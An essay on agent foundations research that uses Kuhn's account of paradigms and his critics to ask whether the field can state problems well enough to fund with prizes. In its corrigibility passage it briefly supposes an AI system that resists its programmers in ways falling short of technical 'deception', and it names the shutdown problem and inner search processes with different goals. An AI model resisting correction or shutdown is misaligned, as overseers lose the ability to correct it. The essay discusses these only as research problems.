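# Can a Field Without a Paradigm State Problems Worth Putting Prizes On? The Case of Agent Foundations

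## Agent foundations, open-problem lists and kinds of prize

Agent foundations is the formal and conceptual study of agency, rational choice and goal-directedness. Most people who work on it do so to help with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend. The field has long lists of open questions and few agreed answers, which makes it awkward to fund by results. If a donor offered ten million dollars for progress, someone would have to write rules for awarding the money, and it isn't obvious what those rules could be.

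Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, faced the same difficulty on a smaller scale in 2022. Kwa offered $5,000 for a proof of John Wentworth's conjecture that any system which steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a model of the world and a search process. Nobody had stated the conjecture mathematically. Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) quotes the terms, under which the money would go to anyone who found "a precise theorem statement" and proved it before Wentworth did. The prize was therefore partly for writing the rule by which a proof would be judged.

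### Agents and expected utility

An agent, roughly, is something that acts to bring about some outcomes rather than others. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2023) describes it as an entity that "does something like maximizing a utility function", with something like a world model and something like a boundary with inputs and outputs. Altair lists what exactly this means as a research problem, so the definition of the field's central term is still an open question.

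A more precise, standard idealisation is the expected-utility maximiser, which assigns a number, the utility, to each outcome and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Suppose an agent must choose between a five-dollar bill and a sealed envelope that has a 60 per cent chance of holding ten dollars and is otherwise empty. If its utility is the number of dollars, the bill is worth 5 and the envelope 0.6 × 10 = 6, so it takes the envelope. If its utility is the square root of the number of dollars, the bill is worth about 2.24 and the envelope 0.6 × 3.16, or about 1.90, so it takes the bill.

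The idea dates back to 1738, when Daniel Bernoulli proposed measuring value by an inner quantity, utility, rather than by money. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its axioms in 1944. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* recounts that early AI researchers built it into their notion of intelligence, counting a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions could be expected to achieve its objectives.

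The calculation assumes a table that lists each available action and what would happen after it. Much of the work in agent foundations is about where that table comes from.

### From the 2014 agenda to "Embedded Agency"

The field got its name from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI announced a research agenda in December 2014. In July 2016 it gave the overview paper a new title beginning with "Agent Foundations" to distinguish this agenda from a second one, according to a note added to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).

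Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, use an analogy with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described the game as a tree of moves that could be searched with backtracking. The full tree is far too big for this to be a practical program, but people now knew what a practical program was approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same kind of understanding of an agent that is smarter than its designers and sits inside the world it acts on.

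They set out fourteen "technical problems" and one "philosophical problem". For some, they could cite existing results. For example, on how to assign starting probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, Marcus Hutter and colleagues had defined a desirable assignment, and Will Sawin and Abram Demski had then proved that no program could approximate it. Other problems are little more than named concerns, such as how to give an AI system a safe incentive to have a low impact on the world.

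Four years later, Demski and Scott Garrabrant reorganized the field's open problems in "Embedded Agency", which later won a prize. It appeared first as a series of posts, starting with MIRI's *Embedded Agents* (2018), and then as a paper (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019). *Embedded Agency* contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game by pressing buttons and watching the screen. He can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same stuff, and her choice of action is itself a fact about it.

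Theorists have a good model of Alexei in Hutter's AIXI, but no such model of Emmy. AIXI is an idealised agent that considers every environment a computer program could generate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, and it stands outside its world, as Alexei does.

Demski and Garrabrant sort Emmy's difficulties into four overlapping areas. Decision theory is about what it means to choose when the choice is part of the world the agent is reasoning about. Embedded world-models is about reasoning with a model that must fit inside an agent smaller than the world, so that the true hypothesis is never among those the agent considers. Robust delegation is about building a successor more intelligent than the agent itself and having grounds to trust it. Subsystem alignment is about the agent's own parts, because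 a search over a rich enough space may find another search process with a different goal.

An example from decision theory illustrates the work. An agent that wants money and can reason about its own source code must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. It should take the ten. Suppose, though, that it decides by searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. Let S be the statement that taking the five yields 5 and taking the ten yields 0.

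- If S had a proof, the agent would find it and take the five.
- The first half of S would then be true. So would the second, because in logic an if-then statement with a false "if" is true whatever follows, and the agent doesn't take the ten.
- A proof of S would therefore make S true, and the agent can prove that much.
- By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, whenever one can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, one can prove the statement outright.

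So S does have a proof, and an agent with enough time to search finds it and takes the five dollars. The derivation is exact, but the standard for repairing the fault is much less so. A one-line program that prints "10" would win a prize for an agent that takes the ten dollars. Demski and Garrabrant want a general account of what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise, and a judge would need a way to tell a right account from a wrong one.

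*2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) describes how MIRI regrouped its problems under a new set of categories. The older categories for trust in smarter successors, error tolerance and value learning mostly merged into robust delegation, and subsystem alignment was new. A donor who had endowed a prize for "error tolerance" would have found that category gone by 2018, though the problems in it remained.

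### Who works on it now

Much of the work now goes on outside MIRI. Demski announced his departure in August 2024. Much of the field publishes on the online forum LessWrong, where the 2025 and 2026 entries on the *Agent Foundations* topic page include a run of papers on learning theory by Vanessa Kosoy, and talks and calls for applicants from Dovetail, Altair's research fellowship. In July 2026 a group called AIXI Labs announced its launch, with money from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, to study safety through variants of Hutter's model. One of its open questions is how best to model embedded agents that reason about themselves as they improve, which is the problem Emmy illustrated eight years earlier.

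The field is small. Iliad planned for about 35 people at the third Agent Foundations conference, a five-day event at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026 (*Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*).

### A vague entry and a precise one

The 2014 agenda has an entry on corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to accept correction from the people responsible for it. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent would have to reason in order to allow for its own design being unfinished and perhaps dangerously wrong. They don't say whether the answer should be a theorem, an algorithm or a design principle, though there are some answers they would reject. For example, an agent penalised for deceiving its programmers has an incentive to resist them in ways that don't meet the technical definition of "deception". But that objection appears in the discussion, and a reader could not have derived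 it from the entry alone.

The next entry is the narrower question of whether one can write a utility function whose maximiser switches its preferences on demand but has no incentive to cause or prevent the switch. This bears on the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when told to, doesn't try to cause or prevent the order, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

For something a mathematician could pick up cold, a better specimen is a conjecture for which Wentworth and David Lorell offered $500. Let X and Y be two random quantities, say the results of two long runs of rolls of the same loaded die. Let L be a third quantity, a candidate for what the two have in common; here, the die's bias. L is a "stochastic natural latent", to within an error ε, if

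I(X; Y | L) ≤ ε,  I(L; Y | X) ≤ ε,  I(L; X | Y) ≤ ε,

where I(A; B | C) is the information A gives about B to someone who already knows C. The first condition means that once you know the bias, one run tells you almost nothing more about the other. By the remaining two, either run alone tells you nearly as much about the bias as both together.

A "deterministic natural latent" keeps the first condition and replaces the others with H(L | X) ≤ ε and H(L | Y) ≤ ε, where H(L | X) is the uncertainty about L that remains once X is known. This is stricter, since either run alone must now determine L almost completely, which rules out the bias to ten decimal places. The conjecture is that if X and Y have a stochastic natural latent to within ε, they also have a deterministic one to within some fixed multiple of ε.

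Wentworth and Lorell published a proof themselves. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen report that they took up the subject at Dovetail to practice the proofs, and that after about twenty hours on this one they found a step that fails and counterexamples to it. They could do that because the statement specified what each step had to prove.

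Even here, some judgement is needed. Harwood and Gillen wanted the multiple to be "reasonably small", for some definition of that phrase, and their numerical searches suggested that about 1.82 would be enough. A computer-checked proof in 2026 used a multiple of 1,771, which later work cut to 96.

### Three kinds of reward

A target prize is money promised in advance for solving a stated problem. Its organiser must be able to state the problem and know what a solution looks like well enough to reject clever answers to a related one. The $500 bounty came close to that standard, but Kwa's did not. Would-be sponsors kept asking Wentworth to judge such prizes, and Wentworth saw that the judge would end up explaining to people why their "solution" wasn't one. Wentworth therefore described the likely failures beforehand. A theorem that a system behaves as if it had a world model would earn nothing,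 because the conjecture is about what is inside the system. A disproof would have to rule out every mathematical framework that plausibly fits the real world, whereas a proof needs only one. If there were more than about four entries, somebody else would have to sift them first.

A judged contest awards prizes to the entries on a theme that a panel ranks highest, so the organiser can run one without a problem statement. It does require a panel that can tell good work from bad by the deadline, and entrants who believe the panel can do this. In a field whose conference holds 35 people, the qualified judges will probably know most of the entrants.

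A retrospective award gives money or honour for work already done, so nobody has to state a problem in advance. The organiser doesn't need to know where the research will go, but must settle who will judge it and how long to wait, and must convince researchers today that the money will still be there. MIRI has judged its own past work, though without awarding money. Soares and Garrabrant scored each area's yearly progress from 1 to 5, based on the importance of that year's most important results. The category that covered reasoning about unproved mathematics and learning about the world from inside it scored 5, 5 and 2 for 2015, 2016 and 2017, while error tolerance, which includes corrigibility, scored 1, 1 and 2. These scores depend on the graders' judgement of what mattered, and the graders worked for MIRI.

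Some researchers hold that agent foundations is pre-paradigmatic, with no shared achievements to guide the choice of problems, and that its main contributions are therefore new questions. They argue that fixed problem lists and prizes cannot reward these contributions, because nobody can write rules for a question that hasn't been asked. Others reply that the field has already produced well-posed problems, such as the shutdown problem, whose statements specify what would count as a solution. They consider each such problem a form of progress in itself, and think a sponsor can offer a prize for solving it.

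## Kuhn's account of puzzles and of fields without a paradigm

The word "pre-paradigmatic" goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. He came to the idea of paradigms after spending 1958–59 at a centre for the behavioural sciences, where he saw social scientists argue openly about which problems and methods were legitimate. Kuhn doubted that physicists or chemists had firmer answers, yet they hardly ever argued about such questions. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) traced the difference to paradigms, which he described as past achievements that a research community accepts as models for further work.

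An achievement can play this part if it is impressive enough to draw a lasting group of researchers away from rival approaches, and unfinished enough to leave them plenty to do. Newton's *Principia* was both. It implied that two unit masses a unit apart attract each other with the same force wherever they are and whatever they are made of, but Newton could solve his own problems without estimating that force. Nobody built an apparatus that could measure it for a century, until Henry Cavendish did in the 1790s, and physicists have kept refining the figure since. Kuhn argues that without the theory they would have had no such quantity to look for and no guarantee that its value was stable. He calls this kind of research "normal science".

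### The two conditions on a puzzle

Kuhn calls the problems of normal science puzzles, and in the book's fourth chapter, *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, he means the comparison with jigsaws and crosswords seriously. Researchers often know roughly what answer they will get. For example, several of Coulomb's contemporaries had predicted his law of electrical attraction before he measured it. But researchers don't know how to get to the answer, and finding a way tests their skill.

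For that test to be fair, researchers must be able to assume that a solution exists. If the pieces of a jigsaw are taken at random from two different boxes, they probably won't fit together, and failing to assemble them is not evidence of a lack of skill. Kuhn puts a cure for cancer and the design of a lasting peace in the same class. He says such pressing problems are "often not puzzles at all", largely because they may have no solution. A problem's importance does not make it a puzzle. A paradigm gives a community a way to pick out problems that it can assume are soluble for as long as it trusts the paradigm. The community may reject other problems, including urgent ones, because it cannot state them with the tools it has.

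A puzzle also needs rules that limit both the acceptable solutions and the steps for reaching them. A child or an artist could scatter jigsaw pieces on a table and make a picture, possibly a better one than the picture on the box, but it wouldn't be a solution. The solver has to use all the pieces, turn their plain sides down and interlock them without forcing them, leaving no holes.

Kuhn uses "rule" loosely, to cover established viewpoints and even preconceptions. For example, someone who builds an instrument to measure the wavelengths of light must show, from accepted optical theory, that the numbers it produces are wavelengths. Otherwise colleagues may well conclude that the builder has measured nothing.

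Kuhn's best example is the moon. In the eighteenth century, scientists kept failing to derive its observed motion from Newton's laws. Some of them proposed replacing the inverse-square law of gravity with one that differed from it at small distances. Kuhn says that this would have changed the paradigm and defined a new puzzle, leaving the old one unsolved. Scientists kept the rules, and in 1750 one of them found out how to apply them successfully. If someone had offered a prize for "an account of the moon's motion", a judge couldn't have decided from the wording alone whether to pay for a new force law, but a judge who shared the Newtonians' commitments would have known to refuse.

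Kuhn doubts that anyone can write down a field's rules completely. Scientists may agree that Newton permanently solved a group of problems and still disagree about which features of his solution made it permanent. Rules derive from paradigms, he writes, but "paradigms can guide research even in the absence of rules." A community may therefore be good at recognising solutions without being able to explain how it does so, which makes it hard for a sponsor to draft the terms of a prize.

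### Research before a paradigm

From antiquity until the end of the seventeenth century, people who studied light belonged to competing schools. Some thought light was particles that bodies give off, some thought it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and others thought it involved something the eye sends out. Each school's theory handled some phenomena well, and the school patched the theory for the rest or left them for later. No writer could take a common body of belief for granted, so each rebuilt the subject from its foundations and wrote as much against the other schools as about nature. Progress was very hard to see except within a school. Kuhn insists that these people were scientists, and that Newton drew on what they had found, but he thinks the net result of their work was "something less than science".

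The study of electricity followed the same pattern. In the first half of the eighteenth century, there were almost as many theories of electricity as important experimenters. One group took attraction to be fundamental and explained repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound. Another thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, and several of its members tried to bottle it. In the 1740s, such attempts led at least two investigators, working independently, to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar was the best argument for his theory, which became the paradigm. By 1780 electrical researchers could take their foundations for granted and were writing articles for one another instead of books for the learned public.

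If a sponsor had asked electricians in 1730 for a list of open problems, the list would probably have been poor. Almost none of the early surveys of electrical effects mention that chaff attracted to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again, because the bounce looked mechanical. Strict prize terms could also have done harm. Franklin never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other, so his theory would not have won a prize for explaining all the known effects.

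### What Kuhn revised in 1969

In the postscript to the book's second edition (1970), Kuhn clarified what he meant by a paradigm, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* notes. He no longer thought that a field matures when it first gets a paradigm, because the competing schools of an immature field have paradigms too, as he had half admitted in the original preface. A field matures when it gains a particular kind of paradigm, one that lets researchers identify challenging puzzles, find clues to solving them and be sure that a clever enough person will succeed. On this view, "pre-paradigm" is strictly a misnomer, and finding commitments that a field's members share doesn't prove that the field is mature.

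Kuhn then separated two meanings of the word. In the broad sense, a paradigm is everything a community of specialists shares, including its laws, its favourite analogies and its standards for a good theory. Such a community might have a hundred members or fewer, so agent foundations isn't too small to have a paradigm. In the narrow sense, which Kuhn considered philosophically deeper, a paradigm is an exemplar: a solved problem from which people learn to recognise and attack similar problems.

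He starts from a familiar complaint. Physics students report that they understood a chapter perfectly and then couldn't do the exercises at the end. They know Newton's second law, f = ma, or force equals mass times acceleration. But to use the law they have to rewrite it for each situation. For a body in free fall it becomes

mg = m(d²s/dt²),

where s is the distance fallen and g the acceleration due to gravity. For a pendulum of length l at an angle θ from the vertical it becomes

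mg sin θ = −ml(d²θ/dt²),

and for a gyroscope one can barely see the resemblance. Students learn to write the right version by doing problems until they can see a new situation as like an old one. Kuhn thinks this ability is the main thing they get from the exercises, and that they couldn't get it from the law alone.

Researchers do the same. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope picks up just enough speed to climb to its starting height on another. Christiaan Huygens used this to analyse a swinging body of any shape, by imagining it as many tiny pendulums that separate in mid-swing. Their common centre of gravity must then rise as far as it had fallen. Daniel Bernoulli saw water running out of a tank as another case. When a little water escapes through a small hole at depth h, the effect on the tank is as though that water had dropped from the surface to the hole. Water moving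 at speed v could rise to a height of v²/2g if it were directed upwards. Setting v²/2g equal to h gives v = √(2gh), the long-sought speed of the jet. All three men relied on one principle, "actual descent equals potential ascent", and Kuhn remarks that those words are almost useless to someone who doesn't know the problems.

### From puzzles to prizes

Kuhn wasn't writing about prizes, but a target prize seems to need both of his conditions. The sponsor needs the rules because, without them, a disappointed entrant can always reply that their answer is better than the one the sponsor asked for. The assumption that a solution exists matters more to the entrants, because they do the work before anyone pays, and if there turns out to be no solution, the sponsor keeps the money.

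A problem can therefore meet one of the two conditions without meeting the other. Finding a cure for a particular cancer isn't a puzzle in Kuhn's sense, because nobody can promise that a cure exists. But doctors could agree on a test for a cure, and a donor could sensibly offer a prize for passing it. The prize would attract fewer people than one for a problem they knew to be soluble, but the donor could still award it fairly. A prize for a problem without rules would be much harder to award fairly, even if everyone were certain that an answer existed.

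A judged contest perhaps needs neither condition, but it is vulnerable if entrants don't trust the panel. Kuhn says that in a mature science only members of the profession judge its achievements, and everyone assumes that they share some basis for judging. A field split into schools has no such basis, so entrants from a losing school could reasonably take the result as evidence about the panel rather than about the entries. Even judges with the same values may apply them differently. For example, Einstein found an inconsistency in the early quantum theory intolerable, while Niels Bohr expected it to work itself out in the ordinary way.

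For a retrospective award, the agreement can come after the work is done. A committee of 1780 could have honoured Franklin, but its members would probably have been his followers. Kuhn says a scientific revolution ends in total victory for one side, whose members then see the history of the subject as progress towards their own views. They would be good at judging what had helped their own school, but not what they had lost through its victory.

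Kuhn rejected the general idea behind a sponsor fixing a list of problems and paying people to treat them as puzzles so that a field matures sooner. In his reply to critics in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), edited by Lakatos and Musgrave, he wrote that social scientists who hope to raise the status of their field by first legislating agreement on fundamentals and then solving puzzles are "badly misconstruing my point". On his account, a field that aims to explain natural phenomena matures when it has a theory from which researchers get concrete predictions that are consistently successful for some interesting class of cases. The theory must also explain why their methods have only limited success and suggest improvements that are hard enough to occupy very able people. Kuhn knew of no recipe for producing such a theory. He recommended that fields without one continue with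 steady criticism and repeated fresh starts, which is roughly what they do anyway.

### One paradigm, several or none

People worried that "paradigm" was too vague even before the book came out. In June 1961, the chemist and former Harvard president James Conant warned Kuhn that readers might dismiss him as a man who used the word as "a magic verbal wand to explain everything". Kindi quotes the letter in *Kuhn's Paradigms*, along with many later complaints.

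The most famous complaint about Kuhn's use of "paradigm" came from Margaret Masterman, who was on his side. Her essay in the 1970 volume lists twenty-one senses of the word in his book and sorts them into a world-view, a set of scientific habits and a concrete device. Kuhn attributed most of the variety to inconsistencies of style. Masterman also argued that the concrete device must be the basic sense, because nobody can solve a puzzle with a world-view. She thought a new science starts with a trick that works and the insight that it applies to the subject, and usually gets its theory much later. For instance, biologists applied a picture of language, with letters, words and punctuation, to the chemistry of genes.

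Masterman's other correction matters more for prizes. She thought Kuhn had failed to distinguish fields with no paradigm from fields with too many. In fields with too many, which for her included the psychology and social science of 1970, each technique defines its own small subfield, and people inside it can solve puzzles and make real progress. But each subfield is narrower and more trivial than the subject as people intuitively understand it, and the subfields' definitions conflict. A sponsor could run good target prizes within individual subfields and still get little help with the question the sponsor cared about. Masterman also warned that normal science can start too early, when people copy one another's technique without checking that it fits the subject. So a field can have well-defined puzzles without having found the right trick.

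The philosopher of mathematics and science Imre Lakatos objected to the idea of a single ruling paradigm. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, he complained that for Kuhn progress begins when criticism gives way to commitment. In the 1970 volume he replied that such monopolies have been rare and brief, and that "the sooner competition starts, the better for progress". He described science as a contest between research programmes, each with a hard core of assumptions that its members don't give up and a protective belt of assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. A programme is progressive if those adjustments extend it to new cases, and degenerating if they only cover problems it already had (Godfrey-Smith 2020, lecture notes). When Bohr's early quantum theory gave the wrong formula for the light that molecules emit, his followers replaced a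 term m² with m(m + 1). Their only good reason for the change was that the new formula fitted the facts, but that would have been enough to win a prize offered for a formula that fitted.

Rival programmes are a problem for a target prize because they may disagree about which rules to keep. The moon's motion was explained by people who kept Newton's law, but Mercury's could not be explained that way. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts slightly faster than Newtonian calculations allow, and for decades astronomers treated this as one of many unsolved difficulties. Einstein explained it with a different theory of gravity. Requiring a derivation from Newton's laws would have been right for a prize on the moon's motion, but in a prize on Mercury's it would have made Einstein's answer ineligible. Looser terms would have let in the modified force laws as well. I don't think better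 drafting could solve this problem, since nobody could have known beforehand which case they were in.

Larry Laudan, a philosopher of science who also criticised Kuhn's picture, kept problem-solving at the centre but widened what counts as a problem. *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality*, a critical reply to Laudan, lists two basic types in his theory, empirical and conceptual. In 1925, for example, Samuel Goudsmit and George Uhlenbeck used electron spin to address an empirical problem, the double lines in the spectra of the alkali metals. But their proposal raised a conceptual problem, because points on the electron's surface had to move faster than light, which conflicts with relativity. Kuhn conceded in 1970 that his book had given too small a role to conflicts within and between theories. This matters for a field like agent foundations, whose problems are mostly conceptual.

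Laudan also thought that science could progress without getting closer to the truth, or at least without anyone being able to tell that it had. Laudan (1981), in *The Philosophy of Progress*, counts a later theory as progress if it solves more of the important problems than its predecessor did, even if it loses some of the old solutions. A theory solves a problem if the theory and the starting conditions together imply a description of whatever posed the problem. By this measure, two rival schools could both be making progress while agreeing on very little, so a sponsor wouldn't have to wait for consensus. But someone has to count the problems and decide how much each one matters. Laudan admitted that he had no unambiguous criteria for either, and listed them among the "promissory notes" that his approach had yet to make good. Rival schools are also likely to disagree about how much each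 problem matters.

### Backing a paradigm before it has results

All these accounts leave researchers with a practical difficulty. Kuhn says a new paradigm is at first mostly a promise of success and has solved fewer problems than its established rival, yet somebody has to work on it. Lakatos wanted scientists to shelter young programmes for a while, and pointed out that the kinetic theory of heat lagged behind its rival for decades before overtaking it in 1905. His advice is reasonable, but it doesn't tell scientists which young programmes to shelter.

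Laudan proposed that scientists should pursue the research tradition whose theories are improving fastest at solving problems, even if another tradition has solved more in total. Von Eckardt (1990) criticised this rule in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, paying particular attention to the dispute over whether cognitive science was worth pursuing. *The Puzzle of Promise, aka "Kuhn's Problem"* (2024) examines how choosing a paradigm can be rational if scientists choose it in defiance of the evidence from problem-solving. The chapter argues that Kuhn's later work contains the materials for a solution, although Kuhn himself never stopped believing that reason doesn't govern the choice.

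This is an argument against sponsors relying on target prizes alone. Target prizes reward solved problems, and a new paradigm has the fewest of those when it most needs people. Grants and judged contests can reward promise, but the judges need a way to recognise it, and the philosophers haven't agreed on one.

### Does mathematics need a paradigm?

Kuhn left mathematics out of his history of immature fields because he thought its first firm paradigms dated from prehistory. Mathematics is therefore an awkward case for anyone who uses his account to argue about prizes. A mathematical statement can be clear to people who share no research programme. Harwood and Gillen could fault the proof about natural latents without agreeing with Wentworth and Lorell about what an agent is. The ordinary standards of proof determine what counts as a solution, as Kuhn's rules do, and agent foundations can borrow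 those standards from mathematics.

Mathematicians also work without assurance that a solution exists. Nobody knew whether that conjecture was true when the $500 was on offer. Kurt Gödel's work of 1931 implies that, if the usual axioms are consistent, some statements of arithmetic can be neither proved nor refuted from them. People work on conjectures anyway, partly because a refutation is also an answer. So a mathematical problem can be well-posed, and suitable for a target prize, without being a puzzle in Kuhn's full sense. Hilbert's list of 1900 is the obvious place to see how much such problems are worth.

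Standards of proof don't settle whether a statement captures the question that people started with. Lakatos, whose philosophy of mathematics the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes as anti-formalist, studied this problem through Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces. A cube has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it has 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. One can say that the formula is false or that the hollow cube isn't a polyhedron, and a proof can't settle which until somebody has chosen a definition. Kwa's bounty left the choice of definitions to the entrants.

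## Whether agent foundations lacks a paradigm

Researchers in agent foundations disagree about how much of their field, like Kwa's bounty, still needs someone to choose the definitions, and they argued about it publicly in 2025 and 2026. Some think researchers have yet to find the field's basic objects. Others think a good deal is already known, or that the field has always had a paradigm and researchers should look for a better one. A few doubt that there is anything neat to find. One person can hold more than one of these views.

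### Still choosing the mathematical objects

Altair, of Dovetail, thinks the field is pre-paradigmatic. The *Pre-paradigmatic* entry in Dovetail's research wiki uses the word in Kuhn's sense. Researchers still roughly agree on which phenomena they want a paradigm for. That is why many of Dovetail's own problems involve finding a definition or "deconfusion", MIRI's term for work that lets people think about a subject without talking nonsense.

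Altair made a fuller case on LessWrong in August 2025, in a post called *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*. Agents exist in the world, so a theory of them, unlike pure mathematics, has to be true of something. But agency doesn't depend on what an agent is made of, so Altair works by reading mathematics books and trying to prove theorems, and has never felt the need for an experiment. Nobody is sure which abstract thing agency is, so researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to use. Altair believes they already have the information they need, because a few decades of living among agents provides enough experience of them. Chemists, by contrast, could not have found the true theory of matter through everyday observation, because too many theories fitted it.

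In a dialogue about how fields acquire paradigms, Altair and Elizabeth, a writer interested in the history of chaos theory, use the theory of computation as their main example. Mathematicians in the early twentieth century all had some idea of an "effective method", a calculation that a person could carry out, and they proposed various formal definitions of it. Alan Turing modelled the person following the instructions. Other mathematicians found his model compelling, and within a few years people had proved that each of the rival definitions was equivalent to it or covered only part of what it covered. None of these mathematicians was trying to predict an observation. Altair doubts that Archimedes could have worked out the theory, since he had no computing machines to point him towards the right concepts, but thinks people in Charles Babbage's day could have done it without knowing anything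 about transistors.

Altair expects a paradigm for agency to arrive the same way, as a framework that everyone reads and recognises as right. When Elizabeth asked whether the field was reducing anyone's confusion yet, Altair replied, "Oh, no." Altair also admitted that people can feel deconfused when their beliefs make no sense, so recognition by itself is weak evidence that a framework is right. In Turing's case the equivalence proofs were much better evidence, because they showed that people who had started from different ideas had defined the same thing.

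Altair's post said that Turing worked on computability so that people could build better computers, and two commenters corrected this. One, gjm, thought that Turing's practical work came out of the theory. The other, dsj, recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing designed the theory to solve Hilbert's *Entscheidungsproblem*. That problem asks for a mechanical procedure that decides whether any given statement of formal logic is provable. Altair hadn't been confident of the original claim and welcomed the correction.

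The correction matters for prizes because the definition that Altair holds up as a model came out of work on a stated problem, whose central term nobody had defined when Hilbert posed it. Someone could have shown that the procedure Hilbert asked for existed by producing it, but to prove that there was none, Turing first had to define what a procedure was.

The longest reply to Altair's post came from an anonymous commenter who doesn't work on AI safety. The commenter objected that researchers who can't think of a relevant experiment can't find out that their theory is wrong. Humans and current AI models are both agents to some extent, the commenter argued, and the models are easy to test. If a theory of agency implies nothing about either, it is hard to see why anyone should trust it about more powerful systems. Altair answered that the post's word "experiments" hadn't meant every kind of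 contact with reality, and that after more than three years' work there was still no theory that made strong claims, so there was nothing to check. Another commenter, Nate Showell, compared the field to string theory and asked for testable predictions. Altair said such predictions were the aim, but had none to offer.

That is a reasonable answer for someone at an early stage, but it gives a sponsor very little to judge by. If Altair is right, every list of problems is provisional, because its entries use terms that the field may later replace. A solution in the wrong terms could be correct but useless. But Hilbert's problem was provisional in the same way, and it was useful because solving it required somebody to supply the missing definition.

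### Already well understood, or partly

Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo who works on AIXI with Hutter, published the post *We are confused about agency* in February 2026. Its title is a phrase that Wyeth constantly hears in the research culture around MIRI, usually as a reason to delay AI development until certain mathematical research is done. Wyeth thinks the phrase also signals membership in that culture, more reliably than the opinion that alignment is hard. That may well be true, but people can repeat a true sentence to fit in, so it doesn't show that the phrase is false. Wyeth argues separately that the phrase is wrong, with about 65 per cent confidence.

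Wyeth argues that statisticians, economists, game theorists and computer scientists have all studied agency and share powerful tools such as probability theory. It is very hard for one person to learn enough of these subjects to see how they connect, but Wyeth thinks existing knowledge is probably enough to spell out most of the concepts the field needs, and finds it hard to call such a field pre-paradigmatic. Agency may be like biological life. Biologists have general principles such as evolution, mechanisms that nearly all organisms share, such as DNA, and limits set by thermodynamics. They also have a huge variety of organisms to study, some more puzzling than others, which makes the subject intricate but doesn't leave them confused about what life is.

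Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has left alignment research, reversed the comparison to argue that people find it hard to notice when they lack a concept. Before Darwin, people could also have pointed to a large literature on living things. After Linnaeus, they had a scheme for classifying all of them and might have concluded that the confusion was over. Even a biologist in 1900 didn't know about gene regulatory networks, in which genes switch one another on and off.

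Wyeth replied that biology before Darwin had no good answer to central questions such as where species come from, and guessed that the theory of agency is more formal, complete and unified than biology was in 1800. Wyeth wondered whether people using the same standard would have mistaken Lamarck's false theory of adaptation for a well-developed one, but thought they could have done so only for a short period, since Lamarck and Darwin were contemporaries. But Lamarck set out his theory in 1809 and Darwin published his in 1859. For fifty years, a well-read naturalist could have had a general explanation of adaptation that was roughly on the right track but wrong, which is what Benson-Tilsen worries about.

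Wyeth does agree with Benson-Tilsen that the field lacks concepts it needs for alignment. For example, nobody knows quite what it would mean for people to be able to read what a learning algorithm has learned, or for one system to reliably let another correct it. Wyeth wants researchers to name these confusions and work on them directly, and says that studying what a mind is would be a strategic mistake if the goal is to understand what trust is. Benson-Tilsen doubts that anyone can separate the two questions, because a mind that can modify itself may discard whichever part of it people have studied, and knowing which parts will last requires a general understanding of minds.

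Even if Wyeth is right about how much people know, a paradigm in Kuhn's sense has to be shared. The introduction to Wyeth's series *AIXI Agent foundations* proposes the theory of AIXI as the field's central paradigm. Researchers would state AIXI's alleged failures rigorously within the theory, and Wyeth expects that many of them can be repaired there or never arise in practice. The framework has also produced a prediction of sorts. AIXI's beliefs come from a "universal distribution", which gives more probability to sequences that short programs can generate. In the thread under Altair's post on LessWrong, Wyeth reported having predicted that language models would be reasonably good at forecasting sequences from this distribution without extra training. Wyeth wrote that they apparently are, but called the evidence very loose.

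But another post in the series, *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, concedes that agent foundations researchers often use AIXI as a negative example. Kosoy's learning theory and Wentworth's natural latents each have their own methods and puzzles. On this evidence, the field resembles those that Masterman thought had too many paradigms.

Within such a subfield, researchers can write precise problems now. Wyeth wrote *Open Problems in AIXI Agent Foundations* so that a decent mathematician could read it, follow up the references and start work. Several of its problems come from the fact that a program can stop. Let P(00) be the probability that a program's output begins with 00. Since the program may halt after those two symbols,

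P(000) + P(001) ≤ P(00),

whereas ordinary probabilities would make the two sides equal. Standard results about probability rely on that equality, and the list asks for versions of integration and of a convergence theorem that can do without it. Wyeth has since marked several of these items as done or mostly done. Others ask exactly how far AIXI lies beyond what a computer can calculate.

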